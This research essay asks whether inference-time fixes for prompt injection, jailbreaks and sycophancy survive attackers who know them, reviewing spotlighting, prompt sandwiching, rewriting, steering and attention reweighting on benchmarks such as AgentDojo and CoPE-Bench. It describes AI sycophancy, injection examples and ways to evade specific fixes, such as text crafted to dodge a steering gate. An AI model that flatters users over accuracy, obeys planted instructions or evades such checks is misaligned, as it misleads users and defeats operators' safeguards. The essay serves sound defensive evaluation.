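# Do inference-time fixes for manipulation and sycophancy hold against attackers who know about them?

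## What an inference-time fix is and who attacks it

A large language model is a program that continues text. A company trains it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, and then runs it without changing them. Each run is called inference. A stranger's email can redirect a trained model that reads the inbox, a determined user can get past its refusals, and it tends to agree with whoever is typing. Retraining is slow and expensive, so many researchers try to repair these faults while the model runs. An inference-time fix changes the prompt, the input, the hidden states, the attention or the decoding (all explained below) but leaves the weights alone. Such fixes often do well in their inventors' own tests, but whether they still work against someone who has studied them depends on what the fix changes and who is trying to get around it.

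### From a prompt to the next word

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the machinery. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. At every position in the text, each layer adds two things to the running total:

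x(l) = x(l−1) + attention(l) + feed-forward(l)

Here x(l) is the hidden state after layer l. The attention term brings in information from earlier positions through several "heads", each of which takes a weighted sum over those positions, with weights that add up to one. The feed-forward term processes each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Because each layer only adds to the running total, a vector that an engineer adds at a middle layer is still in the final sum unless later layers cancel it.

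A fix can act at five places along this path.

1. The prompt. Companies put a standing text, the system prompt, in front of every conversation, and they can write instructions into it. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) uses a plain instruction to stay truthful as its baseline. Against text planted by outsiders, a method called prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material.
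2. A filter or rewrite of the input. A second program, or a second call to the same model, goes over the incoming text first and blocks it or cuts something out, for instance the sentence in which the user announces the answer.
3. The hidden states. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, describe the usual recipe for activation steering: choose a concept, compute a direction for it (often the difference between the hidden states that two contrasting prompts produce), and add that direction at certain layers during generation.
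4. The attention. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, have the model first quote the parts of the input that are user pressure and the parts that are relevant information. In a second call they lower the attention weight of the pressure and raise that of the information.
5. The choice of the next word. A decoding method changes the probabilities just before the program picks a token. DExperts, one of the methods that *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) surveys, combines the model's distribution with those of an "expert" and an "anti-expert" model.

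The third and fourth places are easy to confuse because some methods steer the output of an attention head. This changes what the head adds to the hidden state but not how it weights earlier positions, so these methods count here as hidden-state edits.

Retraining differs from all five because it rewrites the weights. Ostermann and colleagues note that fine-tuning is hard to reverse, whereas an operator can switch off a steering vector or an instruction at once. But an inference-time fix leaves whatever produced the fault in the weights and has to offset it on every run. Sycophancy comes partly from training on human preferences. *PARROT* (2025) cites an analysis of roughly 15,000 pairwise comparisons in which matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being chosen by about 6%. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy of the model can leave the fix out, so the attacker of interest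 is someone facing a system that another party operates, though they may well practise on their own copy.

Limits enforced outside the model are a different kind of measure. In a post on coding agents, Willison (2026), the software developer Simon Willison endorses running them in a sandbox with restricted network access and no credentials. Such limits hold whatever text the model produces. They cap the damage from a successful attack but don't make attacks less likely to succeed. They also don't help much with sycophancy, because a sandbox doesn't stop a wrong answer from reaching the person who asked.

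### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and sycophancy

Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message contains a line telling the assistant to forward the latest bank statement to an outside address. If the assistant forwards it, this is a prompt injection, in which text planted in material the model reads makes it act against its user's wishes. The sender gains and the user is harmed. The attack is possible because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that an outsider can induce to misuse its privileges. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this variety *indirect* prompt injection in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and ties it to one capability, control over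 documents or web pages that the model will later read.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. For example, a user who has been refused instructions for making a dangerous substance might ask for them again as a scene in a thriller. The user gains, while the harm falls on anyone exposed to the substance and on the developer whose restriction failed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) also treats jailbreaks as attacks by the user against the model's designer, and distinguishes them from prompt injections, in which an outsider attacks the user.

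Sycophancy is agreeing with or deferring to the user at the expense of accuracy, and it can happen without an attacker. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied posts on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. One came from a founder who had relied on the chatbot for a startup and then gave it deliberately weak business ideas, all of which it endorsed. Sycophancy often harms the same user who enjoys the agreement. It can also hurt other people, such as friends a user cuts off after hearing that every grievance was justified. A company may gain if flattery keeps customers coming back, and many of the Reddit users suspected this, though their suspicion is not evidence of intent.

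Sycophancy is also the only one of the three that some of its supposed victims want. Noshin and colleagues estimated from word counts that about 10% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about it, and about the same share expressed serious concern. Those who valued it included people dealing with trauma or isolation.

### Static tests, adaptive attacks and what the attacker knows

The simplest way to test a fix is a static test, which runs it on prompts written beforehand. He and colleagues tested theirs on 1,500 inputs built from 300 questions, with the same templates for user pressure throughout. A static test measures how the fix does on those inputs and on others like them, which is enough for many purposes.

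In an adaptive attack, the attacker works out what the fix relies on and looks for inputs where that reliance fails. They can search by hand or use a program that generates candidate prompts, scores them by the defended system's responses, and repeatedly varies the best ones. Nasr and colleagues criticise the practice of researchers testing their own defense with an off-the-shelf, general-purpose attack algorithm, run unaltered and on a small budget. This produces new prompts, but the search isn't tailored to how the defense works.

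How well an attacker's search works depends on what the attacker can see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access. An attacker with outputs only sees just the text, so a near miss looks much like a complete failure. An attacker with output scores also sees the model's output probabilities, and can tell when a change of wording has made a very unlikely forbidden answer slightly more likely. An attacker with weights and gradients (white-box access) can compute how the output would respond to small changes in the numerical form of the input, and use the result to choose which tokens to replace.

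Knowing the fix is separate from having access to the model. An attacker may have the system prompt word for word but no weights, or may have downloaded the weights without learning which direction the operator adds, at which layer and how strongly. NIST's definition of white-box attacks covers both knowledge and access, since it includes adaptive attacks where "knowledge of the mitigations" is explicitly tracked. For inference-time fixes it is better to separate them, because "white-box" can otherwise describe an attack on the bare model by someone who has never seen the fix. The strongest attacker has the weights and the exact fix with all its settings.

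Cryptographers have long assumed that attackers know a system's design. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist teaching in Paris, published six requirements for military ciphers. The second, as translated in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), is that a cipher should stay safe even after its design has fallen into enemy hands. Only the key is secret, and the third requirement is that the key be easy to change. Claude Shannon later shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system". Designs leak through staff, captured equipment or patient observation, and replacing a whole design is far harder than replacing a key. Designers do not have to publish the method. Petitcolas points out that they need only treat it as public while they are creating it.

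The wording of one sycophancy fix leaked within days. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable". The company's first remedy had been a new system prompt, which told the model to be direct and to avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery. Willison (2025) asked publicly whether anyone had captured the old and new versions, found that a well-known jailbreaker had extracted both, and posted the differences. OpenAI later said that the new prompt was a temporary workaround during the rollback, so the leak probably did little harm. But it shows that one should expect the wording of a prompt-level fix to stay private for only days when millions of people can query the model.

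Most fixes also have no equivalent of a cryptographic key. When a cipher's key leaks, it can be replaced with a new random one that the old key gives no clue to. An operator can reword a leaked system prompt in minutes, but a reworded instruction to be honest will share most of the old one's weaknesses. A steering vector is harder to extract through a chat window, but the method for computing such vectors is public, and an attacker with the same weights could probably compute a close match.

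A reasonable objection to white-box testing is that real attackers rarely have gradients. NIST calls white-box assumptions very strong and black-box attacks the most practical. It says the purpose of white-box testing is to find the worst case and evaluate mitigations, and results should be read with that purpose in mind. A fix that fails against an attacker with full knowledge may still hold up for a while against ordinary ones, but testing it only against ordinary attackers leaves its worst case unknown. The gap between ordinary and white-box attackers can also be narrower than it looks, because attacks developed on an open model sometimes transfer to closed ones.

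### Does a sycophancy fix have an adversary?

Prompt injection and jailbreaks involve an attacker by definition. It is less clear whether sycophancy does. The answer differs for three people, and discussions of the subject tend to conflate them.

The first kind of user is mistaken and keeps insisting. A man who is sure that antibiotics will cure his cold tells the chatbot so three times, more firmly each time. He isn't trying to defeat a safeguard, and he would be better off if the chatbot didn't give in. But he still puts pressure on it, and such pressure takes more forms than a short list of templates can cover. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that sycophancy rose in six models as the user's wording expressed more commitment. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that identity cues such as "professor" or "expert" also push models towards deference. *SyPS*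 (2026) observes that real users rarely phrase a situation neutrally, so a test built on one neutral prompt may understate the risk. The right test for this user is a broad and realistic sample of people in conversations of realistic length, with no optimizer, since he isn't searching for prompts that work.

The second person wants the chatbot to agree with her and has noticed what makes it do so. Perhaps she needs its verdict to show her husband, or she misses the warmth of an older version. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how attached some users had become to the older model when OpenAI released GPT-5, which the company said was less sycophantic. This user sees only outputs and works by trial and error. Her method is slow and takes few resources, but it is still an adaptive attack in the ordinary sense of the term, even if she doesn't think of it as one.

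In *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, An, Song and colleagues (2026) ran about 30,000 multiple-choice questions through six models to test how a user's wording affects whether a model yields to a wrong answer. The user suggested the wrong answer, and the researchers switched four styles of pressure on and off: demands for obedience, mild insults, approval offered on condition of compliance, and insistence that only the user's version of reality counts. On GPT-5 the last style had by far the largest effect. Its regression coefficient was 2.34, with "off" coded as −1 and "on" as +1, which means that adding the style multiplied the odds of yielding by about 110. Demands for obedience multiplied GPT-5's odds by nearly seven, but *lowered* those of Gemini 2.5 Pro by almost half. The models date from 2025, and multiple-choice questions are very different from a conversation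 about a quarrel with a husband. Still, the reversal suggests that a user has to learn separately which pressures work on each model, and that a fix designed for the pressure that works on one model could miss the pressure that works on another.

The third is an outsider who writes something the model must judge. For example, a job applicant might add to a CV that will be screened automatically that two senior experts have already rated him the strongest candidate, or a seller might fill a product page with confident testimonials. Neither text needs to contain an instruction, so a defense that looks for instructions in data could miss both. They exploit the same deference that makes models give in to users. The writer is an adversary in the full sense, because he gains at the expense of the person relying on the model's judgment and has every reason to study the fix.

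Fixes aimed at the first person may even help the third. In the benchmark that He and colleagues built, the correct answer is whatever the supplied document supports, even when the document is deliberately false. This suits their goal of measuring whether models update on context. But their method amplifies passages that the model has picked out as relevant, and a planted document is written to look relevant. Their test passages are substituted facts and short notes, none of them written to fool the selection step.

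One objection to treating sycophancy as a security problem is that hardly any users belong to the second or third group. We learn little about a worried patient from strings found by gradient search, and a team that concentrates on those strings may neglect the patient. Evidence from Reddit gives this objection some support. Noshin and colleagues collected 3,600 posts and some 140,000 comments by 54,014 people from the second half of 2025. Most of the prompts these people shared were meant to make ChatGPT *less* agreeable, and about 8% of the discussion concerned custom prompts or instructions for that purpose.

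The reply is that wordings can spread by selection, with no one planning an attack. People keep the phrasings that get them what they want and post some of them, and others copy what works. This is already happening on the forum, among thousands of participants with no special access to the model. One user advised asking about a food's benefits and drawbacks in general, because a question that mentions feeling ill after eating it draws an answer slanted towards an allergy. Anyone who reads that tip learns both how to avoid a slanted answer and how to get one. The study does not document similar sharing of wordings that restore agreement after a company has installed a fix, so on that point the reply rests on analogy. The analogy is fairly close, because many people on the same forum said they liked being agreed with.

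## How the fixes work and how they score on fixed tests

Inventors of inference-time fixes usually report a large gain on a static test. How much of that gain would remain against an attacker depends on what the fix relies on and whether the test varied it. For example, a fix that relies on spotting opinions can score well on a test where every opinion contains "I think" or "I don't think", even if it misses opinions worded differently.

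### Marks, reminders and instructions in the prompt

Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from the operator's instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document and tells the model never to obey anything between them. Datamarking replaces every space in the document with a symbol, so the text is marked throughout. Encoding converts the document into a code such as base64, which strong models can read without help.

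The test set was 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing a variation of the same attack, an instruction to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. An attack counted as successful only if the model abandoned the task completely. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised these documents without protection, 50 to 60% of the attacks succeeded. A plain warning in the system prompt barely changed the success rate. Delimiters halved it, datamarking cut it to about 3%, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did not lower the model's scores on four standard language benchmarks. Encoding made GPT-3.5-Turbo perform much worse because it made decoding mistakes, but GPT-4 handled encoded text adequately.

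Hines and colleagues assume that the whole system prompt will leak, so they advise against delimiting, because anyone who knows the symbol can type it and seem to close the document early. Datamarking at spaces fails on text that has no spaces. To address both problems, they propose placing the marks at random positions and drawing a new marker for every request. A five-character marker drawn from 30 possible characters has 30⁵, or about 24 million, possible values, which makes this one of the few fixes with something like a cryptographic key. But a secret marker only stops an attacker from forging the mark. The model can still follow an instruction that is correctly marked, and an attacker who knows about spotlighting would try to make it do so.

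It isn't clear why the marks help, as Hines and colleagues acknowledge. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) examines a version that inserts markers into emails every eight characters, and attributes the effect mainly to the markers breaking up the tokens of the planted instruction. If that is right, the protection depends on how the instruction's wording splits into tokens, so it will work better against some wordings than others. Microsoft (2025) still lists spotlighting among its preventive measures, with detection tools as a further layer.

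Prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, assumes that planted text works by distracting the model. The usual fixed test for it is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulated office where an agent has tools for email, Slack messages, travel bookings and bank payments, and some of the data it reads contains planted instructions. The test has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 cases. A program checks the outcome, such as whether money has moved. The researchers avoided using a second model as the judge because planted instructions that fool the agent might fool the judge too.

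Nasr and colleagues found that the benchmark's ready-made attacks had success rates as low as 1% against spotlighting and sandwiching, or about six cases in 629. When they searched for attacks against each defense, the rate rose above 95%. Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's request, which does little against planted text that presents itself as a step the request requires.

Instructions not to defer to the user work much less consistently, even on static tests. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, an instruction to stay truthful cut the rate at which Llama-3.2-3B abandoned correct answers from 51.7% to 37.5%, but left Gemma-3-4B's rate unchanged at 40.7%. In *THESIS-MoE*, Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026) told three models to be objective, and all three became *more* sensitive to the user's stated opinion, by 8 to 29%. A prompt from He and colleagues that spells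 out the difference between contextual information and unsupported claims did better, beating two kinds of activation steering on all five models in their two-turn test.

Some of this inconsistency may come from mixing up two failures, abandoning a right answer under pressure and having a wrong answer to begin with. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, recorded whether a model answered correctly without pressure before pressing it to reconsider. Llama 3.1 8B switched from a wrong answer to another answer in about 42% of trials, more often than it abandoned a right one. In those trials, telling the model to stand firm would at best have preserved its first mistake. Of the four prompts they compared, asking the model to reason step by step, or to reason in English before answering in another language, worked better than telling it to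 resist or recasting the user as a third party.

The anti-sycophancy prompt tells the model to hold its position when it believes it is correct. Many such instructions need a condition like this so that the model can still admit errors. But a persistent user can exploit the condition, because if she gets the model to doubt its answer, it can give in without disobeying the instruction.

### Rewriting the question before answering it

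A model can't defer to an opinion that it never reads. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, therefore call the model twice. If x is the user's text, the two calls are

x′ = LLM(rewriting instruction + x)

y = LLM(x′)

The rewriting instruction is to extract the part of the text that is unbiased and not the user's opinion. The second call receives only this extract. In one example, the user asks which American actor also performs with the band Dogstar and suggests Johnny Depp. LLaMA-2-70B-chat agrees and invents a history of Depp's time in the band. After the rewrite drops the suggestion, the same model correctly names Keanu Reeves.

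Researchers tested the method on 200 trivia prompts, each containing a stock sentence that gave the user's opinion. LLaMA-2-70B-chat answered 62.8% correctly with the opinion in place, 80.3% after rewriting its own input, and 82.0% when the researchers removed the opinion themselves. The rewrite therefore recovered about nine-tenths of the loss. The opinions were easy to find, though. They followed three templates, two suggesting an answer and one rejecting an answer, and all three ended with the user admitting they were really not sure.

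The rewriter can also delete useful evidence along with the user's opinion. This test could not show that, because the trivia prompts contained nothing worth keeping except the question. When He and colleagues ran the method on Qwen3.5-9B with inputs that could include a relevant passage, it cut the rate at which the model followed a user's wrong claim from 24.5% to 9.3%. But the rate at which the model used a passage that should have changed its answer also fell, from 50.5% to 31.3%.

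The rewriter is the same model that is swayed by opinions, and it has to read an opinion in order to remove it. An attacker would write text that the model mistakes for background. The job applicant who claims that two senior experts rated him first already does this, because his claim looks like a fact. If the claim survives the rewrite, it may influence the model more than before, because the rewriting prompt puts the remaining text under the label "Unbiased text context".

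### Subtracting the user's influence from the next word

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy in Vision-Language Models*, also neutralise the question, but keep the original for comparison. Their models answer questions about images. At each step the model computes logits twice, once for the neutral question and once for the leading one, and the program combines them:

p = softmax[(1 + α) · logit(neutral) − α · logit(leading)]

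Suppose a photo shows a dog. The user asks whether there is a dog in it and adds that there doesn't seem to be one. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Logit for "yes" | Logit for "no" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 2.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Leading question | 0.5 | 2.0 | 18% |
| Combined, α = 1 | 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 | 2 × 1.0 − 2.0 = 0 | 97% |

The result is more confident than the answer to the neutral question. With two possible answers, it is easy to see why. Write m for the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". Then

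m(combined) = m(neutral) + α · [m(neutral) − m(leading)]

The method takes the neutral answer and moves it *away* from the user's hint by α times the distance the hint had moved the answer. In the example, this gives 1 + (1 + 1.5) = 3.5.

The same arithmetic can give the wrong answer when the hint is true. Suppose the user correctly insists that there is a dog, which raises the leading margin to 4. The combined margin is 1 + (1 − 4) = −2, and the probability of "yes" drops to 12%, so the model denies that there is a dog because the user pointed it out. At α = 1, this happens whenever a true hint more than doubles the neutral margin. Zhao and colleagues also raise α as the two sets of probabilities diverge, so the hints that influence the model most get the strongest correction.

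As a safeguard, they use a filter that discards any token whose original probability is too small a fraction of the top token's. In the second example, "no" is less than 2% as likely as "yes" under the leading question, so a filter with a 10% threshold would remove it. When the hints were correct, accuracy mostly held, with minor drops. A second component, meant to correct for emotional wording, has no effect as written. It multiplies every token's probability by the same number, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one, which cancels the multiplication. Scaling the logits would have an effect, and perhaps their code does that.

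On the hardest part of a benchmark of questions about whether an object is in a picture, the model Qwen-VL scored 82.2% with neutral questions, 49.0% with leading ones, and 85.6% with leading ones plus the fix. Scores recovered less fully elsewhere. On a set of questions about real-world scenes, leading questions cut CogVLM2's score from 63.7% to 9.2%, and the fix raised it to 47.7%. With the fix, answers took roughly 20 to 37% longer.

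A score above the neutral baseline may be partly due to the design of the test. Every hint in the main test was false. On a yes-or-no question, a hint that is always false gives away the correct answer, so a method that moves away from hints scores higher. A user who has worked out how the fix behaves could argue for "yes" to get a "no". Whether this works depends on the filter, and the main test could not show it because all the hints were false.

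### Steering the hidden states

In its basic form, activation steering takes its direction from two averages of the hidden state h at one layer, one over examples that show the behaviour and one over matched examples that don't:

v = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it)

h′ = h + αv

If v points towards sycophancy, a negative α steers away from it. This adds almost no computation at run time, but it pushes every input by the same amount, even when the user has said nothing to defer to. He et al. compared their own method with the standard version, which raised the rate at which Qwen3.5-9B followed wrong claims from 24.5% to 32.1%. They had fitted the vector on a mixture of situations, including some with no user pressure, so the test was not the most favorable one for steering.

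*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* aims more narrowly. The researchers asked two small models the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and then challenged each answer with a phrase such as "are you sure?". For every attention head they trained a simple classifier to predict from the head's output whether the model would abandon a correct answer. The classifier's weights w give the direction, and the edit is

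h′ = h + α · σ · w / ‖w‖

where σ is a scaling factor and a negative α again steers away from deference. They applied it only to the heads whose classifiers did best.

This cut the share of correct answers that Llama-3.2-3B abandoned from 51.7% to 25.0%, and Gemma-3-4B's share from 40.7% to 34.4%. Pushing Llama's heads in a random direction also lowered its share, to 42.7%, so about a third of its improvement may have little to do with sycophancy. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the steered Llama still abandoned 58.8% of its correct answers, compared with 63.9% without steering and 58.3% with a plain instruction. Classifiers trained on whole layers had predicted the behaviour with up to 99.6% accuracy, but steering along their directions helped much less.

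The chosen heads pay most attention to the late part of the dialogue, where the user expresses doubt and the model begins to apologise. A user might therefore get around the fix by leading the model to a wrong answer without voicing doubt, for instance by supplying a false premise before asking, because these heads may then carry less of the influence. The researchers tested one form of pressure, so their scores don't show whether this would work.

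Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, start from the words that make a model defer. In each prompt, a made-up professor endorses a wrong option on an MMLU question. Their method has four steps.

1. Collect the cases in which the model sides with the professor.
2. Estimate how much each token pushed the model towards its answer, using gradients, and pick the five that pushed hardest.
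3. Run the prompt again with those five blanked out, and record how the hidden state changes.
4. Average the changes over up to 50 cases to get v. At run time, add αv to the hidden state and rescale the result to its original length.

The test used 285 questions with three wrong endorsements each, for a total of 855 prompts, and covered five models and six arrangements of the prompt. Sycophancy fell in all 30 combinations of model and arrangement. In the best result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering reduced the share of prompts on which the model followed the professor from 76.5% to 24.3%. The largest drop was for Llama-3.0-8B-Instruct, from 96.1% to 25.1%.

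These endpoints are suspiciously close to 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. A model that ignored the professor completely and got a share *a* of the questions right would still appear sycophantic on (1 − *a*)/3 of the prompts, because each wrong answer would match one of the three endorsements. Pokharel and Agrawal measured Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct's accuracy at 63% on 100 English questions from a version of MMLU. At that accuracy, a model that ignored the professor would appear sycophantic on about 12% of the prompts. For the rate to reach 24.3%, its accuracy would have to be 27%.

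So either the steered model still deferred fairly often, or steering had damaged its ability to answer. Nguyen and colleagues read the convergence as a sign that steering brings different models to a similar state in which they no longer defer, but they would need to measure accuracy on the same prompts, not just how often the models follow the professor, to distinguish this from guessing. The formula also *adds* a vector that is supposed to represent the influence of the professor's words, where one would expect a subtraction, though this may only be a notation error.

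They also derived the vector from the same 855 prompts they scored it on, and chose the layer and strength using 72 of them. Within each arrangement, the professor's claim had the same wording, which an attacker would start by changing. Their measurements suggest that this matters. In four of the five models, the bare claim about the answer accounted for more of the professor's influence when the model agreed with the professor than when it didn't, and moving the claim closer to the end of the prompt raised sycophancy by up to 9.9 percentage points.

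Hassani and colleagues address the objection that a fixed vector acts on every input alike. They work with mixture-of-experts models, in which many of the feed-forward layers consist of separate "experts" and a router sends each token to a few of them. To find the direction, they compare the same question with and without the user's opinion while holding the answer fixed. This separates the effect of hearing an opinion from the effect of giving a particular answer. They then compare two ways to remove it from a component's output o, where d is the direction and d̂ is d scaled to length one:

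fixed: o′ = o − c · ‖d‖ · d̂

conditional: o′ = o − c · (o · d̂) · d̂

The term o · d̂ measures how much of the direction is present in o. If it is 4 in one output and 0 in another, a fixed subtraction of 3 removes too little from the first, leaving 1, and pushes the second to −3 even though it had nothing to remove. Conditional subtraction with c = 1 leaves 0 in both. A third version trains a small gate that sets the strength of the intervention based on the component's activity, while the model's weights stay frozen.

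The *belief push* is how far the user's opinion shifts the gap between the logits of two answers. The trained gate removed 90% of it in OLMoE, 63% in Qwen1.5-MoE and 32% in Granite. Conditional subtraction removed less in OLMoE (77%) but more in Qwen1.5-MoE (87%) and Granite (60%). Fixed subtraction removed between 31% and 42%, and it reduced scores on school mathematics problems by a quarter or more, whereas the conditional methods mostly preserved them.

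The two conditional methods are not fully selective. MMLU questions don't include a user's opinion, so an edit that acted only on opinions would not change MMLU scores. Under both methods, the scores fell to between 80 and 89% of their original level, a larger drop than under fixed subtraction. The direction probably carries something the models need to answer ordinary questions. Hassani and colleagues also apply every edit only at the token where the model gives its multiple-choice answer, so they have not yet shown that the edits work in a conversation.

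Conditional steering works only if undue influence shows up along the direction that the engineers measured. An attacker would look for text that persuades the model while keeping o · d̂ near zero, so that the gate doesn't apply a correction. If they had the weights, they could compute o · d̂ for every candidate text.

### Turning down the pressure, and a test that also catches stubbornness

SPAE is the method of He and colleagues in which a first call quotes the pressure and the relevant information, and a second call reweights the attention to each. If a set of tokens holds a share s of a head's attention, multiplying their weights by λ and rescaling everything to add up to one gives them a new share:

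s′ = λs / (1 + (λ − 1)s)

On Qwen3.5-9B, SPAE sets λ to 0.3 for pressure. For information, it calculates the λ needed to raise the information's share of attention by 50 percentage points, up to a ceiling of 70%. Suppose that a head gives 40% of its attention to the user's insistence, 20% to a relevant passage and 40% to everything else. Turning down the pressure cuts its share to about 17% and lifts the passage's to about 28%. Raising the passage to the 70% ceiling then reduces the pressure to about 7%. Some of the models also have layers that don't use this kind of attention and instead store information from each token in a running memory. In those layers, SPAE changes how strongly the selected tokens write to the memory.

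He and colleagues built CoPE-Bench to test this. A fix can seem to cure sycophancy when it has only made the model stubborn, because a model that never changes its mind would get a perfect score on any test made up of false claims by users. CoPE-Bench therefore puts every question in six conditions. Suppose the question is who wrote *Frankenstein*, and someone has edited a passage to name Jane Austen.

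| Condition | Added to the question | Answer that counts as right | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing | Mary Shelley | Shows that the model knows the answer |
| Correct pressure | The user insists on Shelley | Mary Shelley | Catches a fix that rejects users who are right |
| Incorrect pressure | The user insists on Bram Stoker | Mary Shelley | Catches sycophancy |
| Consistent information | A passage naming Shelley | Mary Shelley | Catches a fix that impairs reading |
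| Conflicting information | The passage naming Austen | Jane Austen | Catches stubbornness |
| Joint | The Austen passage, and a user who insists on Stoker | Jane Austen | Separates the two failures |

The joint condition is the most informative because each answer indicates a different behavior. "Shelley" means the model stuck to what it knew, "Stoker" means it gave in to the user, and "Austen" means it updated on the passage, since it can't have learned the edited fact in training.

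The researchers then compute two rates. *Pressure following* is how often the model gives the user's wrong answer in the two conditions where the user gives one. *Updating* is how often it adopts the passage's answer in the two conditions where the passage conflicts with the model's prior knowledge. They count only questions that the unmodified model got right in the neutral condition, which leaves 182 of the 300 for Qwen3.5-9B.

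| Method on Qwen3.5-9B | Pressure following | Updating |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 24.5% | 50.5% |
| System 2 Attention | 9.3% | 31.3% |
| Basic steering vector | 32.1% | 50.0% |
| AutoPASTA | 30.8% | 58.2% |
| SPAE | 6.0% | 60.2% |

SPAE does best on both pressure following and updating. He and colleagues report that it reduces pressure following from 30.8% to 6.0%, where 30.8% is the rate for AutoPASTA, an earlier method that amplifies relevant passages without turning down pressure. AutoPASTA is the strongest rival on the balance between the two rates, but on pressure following alone it is worse than no fix at all. Fairer comparisons for SPAE's 6.0% are the unmodified model's 24.5% and System 2 Attention's 9.3%. The result is still good, particularly because System 2 Attention also greatly reduced updating.

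When He and colleagues removed all attention to the pressure, pressure following fell further, to 1.9%, but accuracy with users who were right dropped from 97.3% to 92.9%. They chose the milder setting to avoid this loss of accuracy.

The fix depends on the model recognising pressure. When the same number of tokens was chosen at random instead of by the model, pressure following was 30.2% and updating fell to 42.0%. Across the main models, the first call was better at finding pressure than at finding information. But CoPE-Bench uses a fixed set of templates for pressure and always puts it after the question, so the pressure is about as easy to recognise as possible.

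A mistake in this step can leave the user worse off than no fix, because SPAE then amplifies pressure that looks like evidence instead of suppressing it. For example, if a seller's planted testimonial holds 40% of a head's attention and the model classifies it as relevant information, SPAE raises that share to 70%.

### What a static score can and cannot show

Static tests are good for ruling out fixes whose flaws appear even without an attacker. Hassani and colleagues used one to find that telling a model to be objective can backfire, and CoPE-Bench showed that System 2 Attention discards evidence. Static tests are also the natural way to measure benign utility and to compare two versions of a fix on identical inputs.

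Even for these purposes, the numbers are imprecise. SPAE's 6.0% is 22 failures in 364 inputs. If the inputs are treated as independent, the true rate for inputs of this kind could be about 4 to 9%. That range is probably too narrow, because each question appears twice. Testing more questions would narrow the uncertainty but would not make the result apply to other kinds of pressure.

An attacker chooses inputs rather than drawing them at random, so the average success rate matters less to them than whether a successful input exists and how long it takes to find. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who learns nothing between attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 emails and a 95% chance in 300. Real attempts are not independent, and a 1% rate on AgentDojo might mean that attacks always succeed in six of the 629 cases and never in the rest.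 That would still be a problem for the operator, because an attacker who finds one of the six can use it repeatedly.

A subtler problem is that the same people often write both the fix and the test. Hines and colleagues also tried putting a few examples of attacks, with the right responses, into the system prompt. Attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo then succeeded in fewer than 5% of documents, but they warn readers not to trust this figure. Their examples and test attacks both came from what researchers already knew about prompt injection, so the test could not show how the model would handle a new kind of attack. They recommend spotlighting instead, arguing that it targets the structural weakness and should generalise better. This argument rests on how spotlighting works, and their keyword attacks could not confirm it.

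Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is extremely easy to build a defense that stops a given attack without being robust. They designed AgentDojo so that others could add attacks, and they sometimes score a defense against several attacks together, counting a case as lost if any of them succeeds. This comes closer to testing against an attacker who can choose between attacks, but only if the collection includes attacks written with the defense in mind.

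## Image-classifier defenses that failed when re-attacked

Image recognition has the longest record of attacks designed against a known defense. Researchers have been defending image classifiers for over a decade, often with methods that act while the model runs. Between 2017 and 2022, a handful of outsiders, most often the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, re-attacked those defenses.

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The alteration has to stay within a limit, so that a person would still see the same picture. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photos in ten classes, the usual limit lets each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, move by at most 8. An attacker who has the weights finds the alteration by following gradients. They define a loss L that grows as the classifier gets more wrong about the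 true label y, compute how L would respond to a small change in every pixel, and move all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it:

x(i+1) = Proj[x(i) + α · sign(∇L(x(i), y))]

α is the step size, and Proj trims the result back to the limit. The attacker repeats this step tens or thousands of times. *Robust accuracy* is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. It can fall well below the 10% expected from guessing, because the attacker pushes every image towards a wrong answer.

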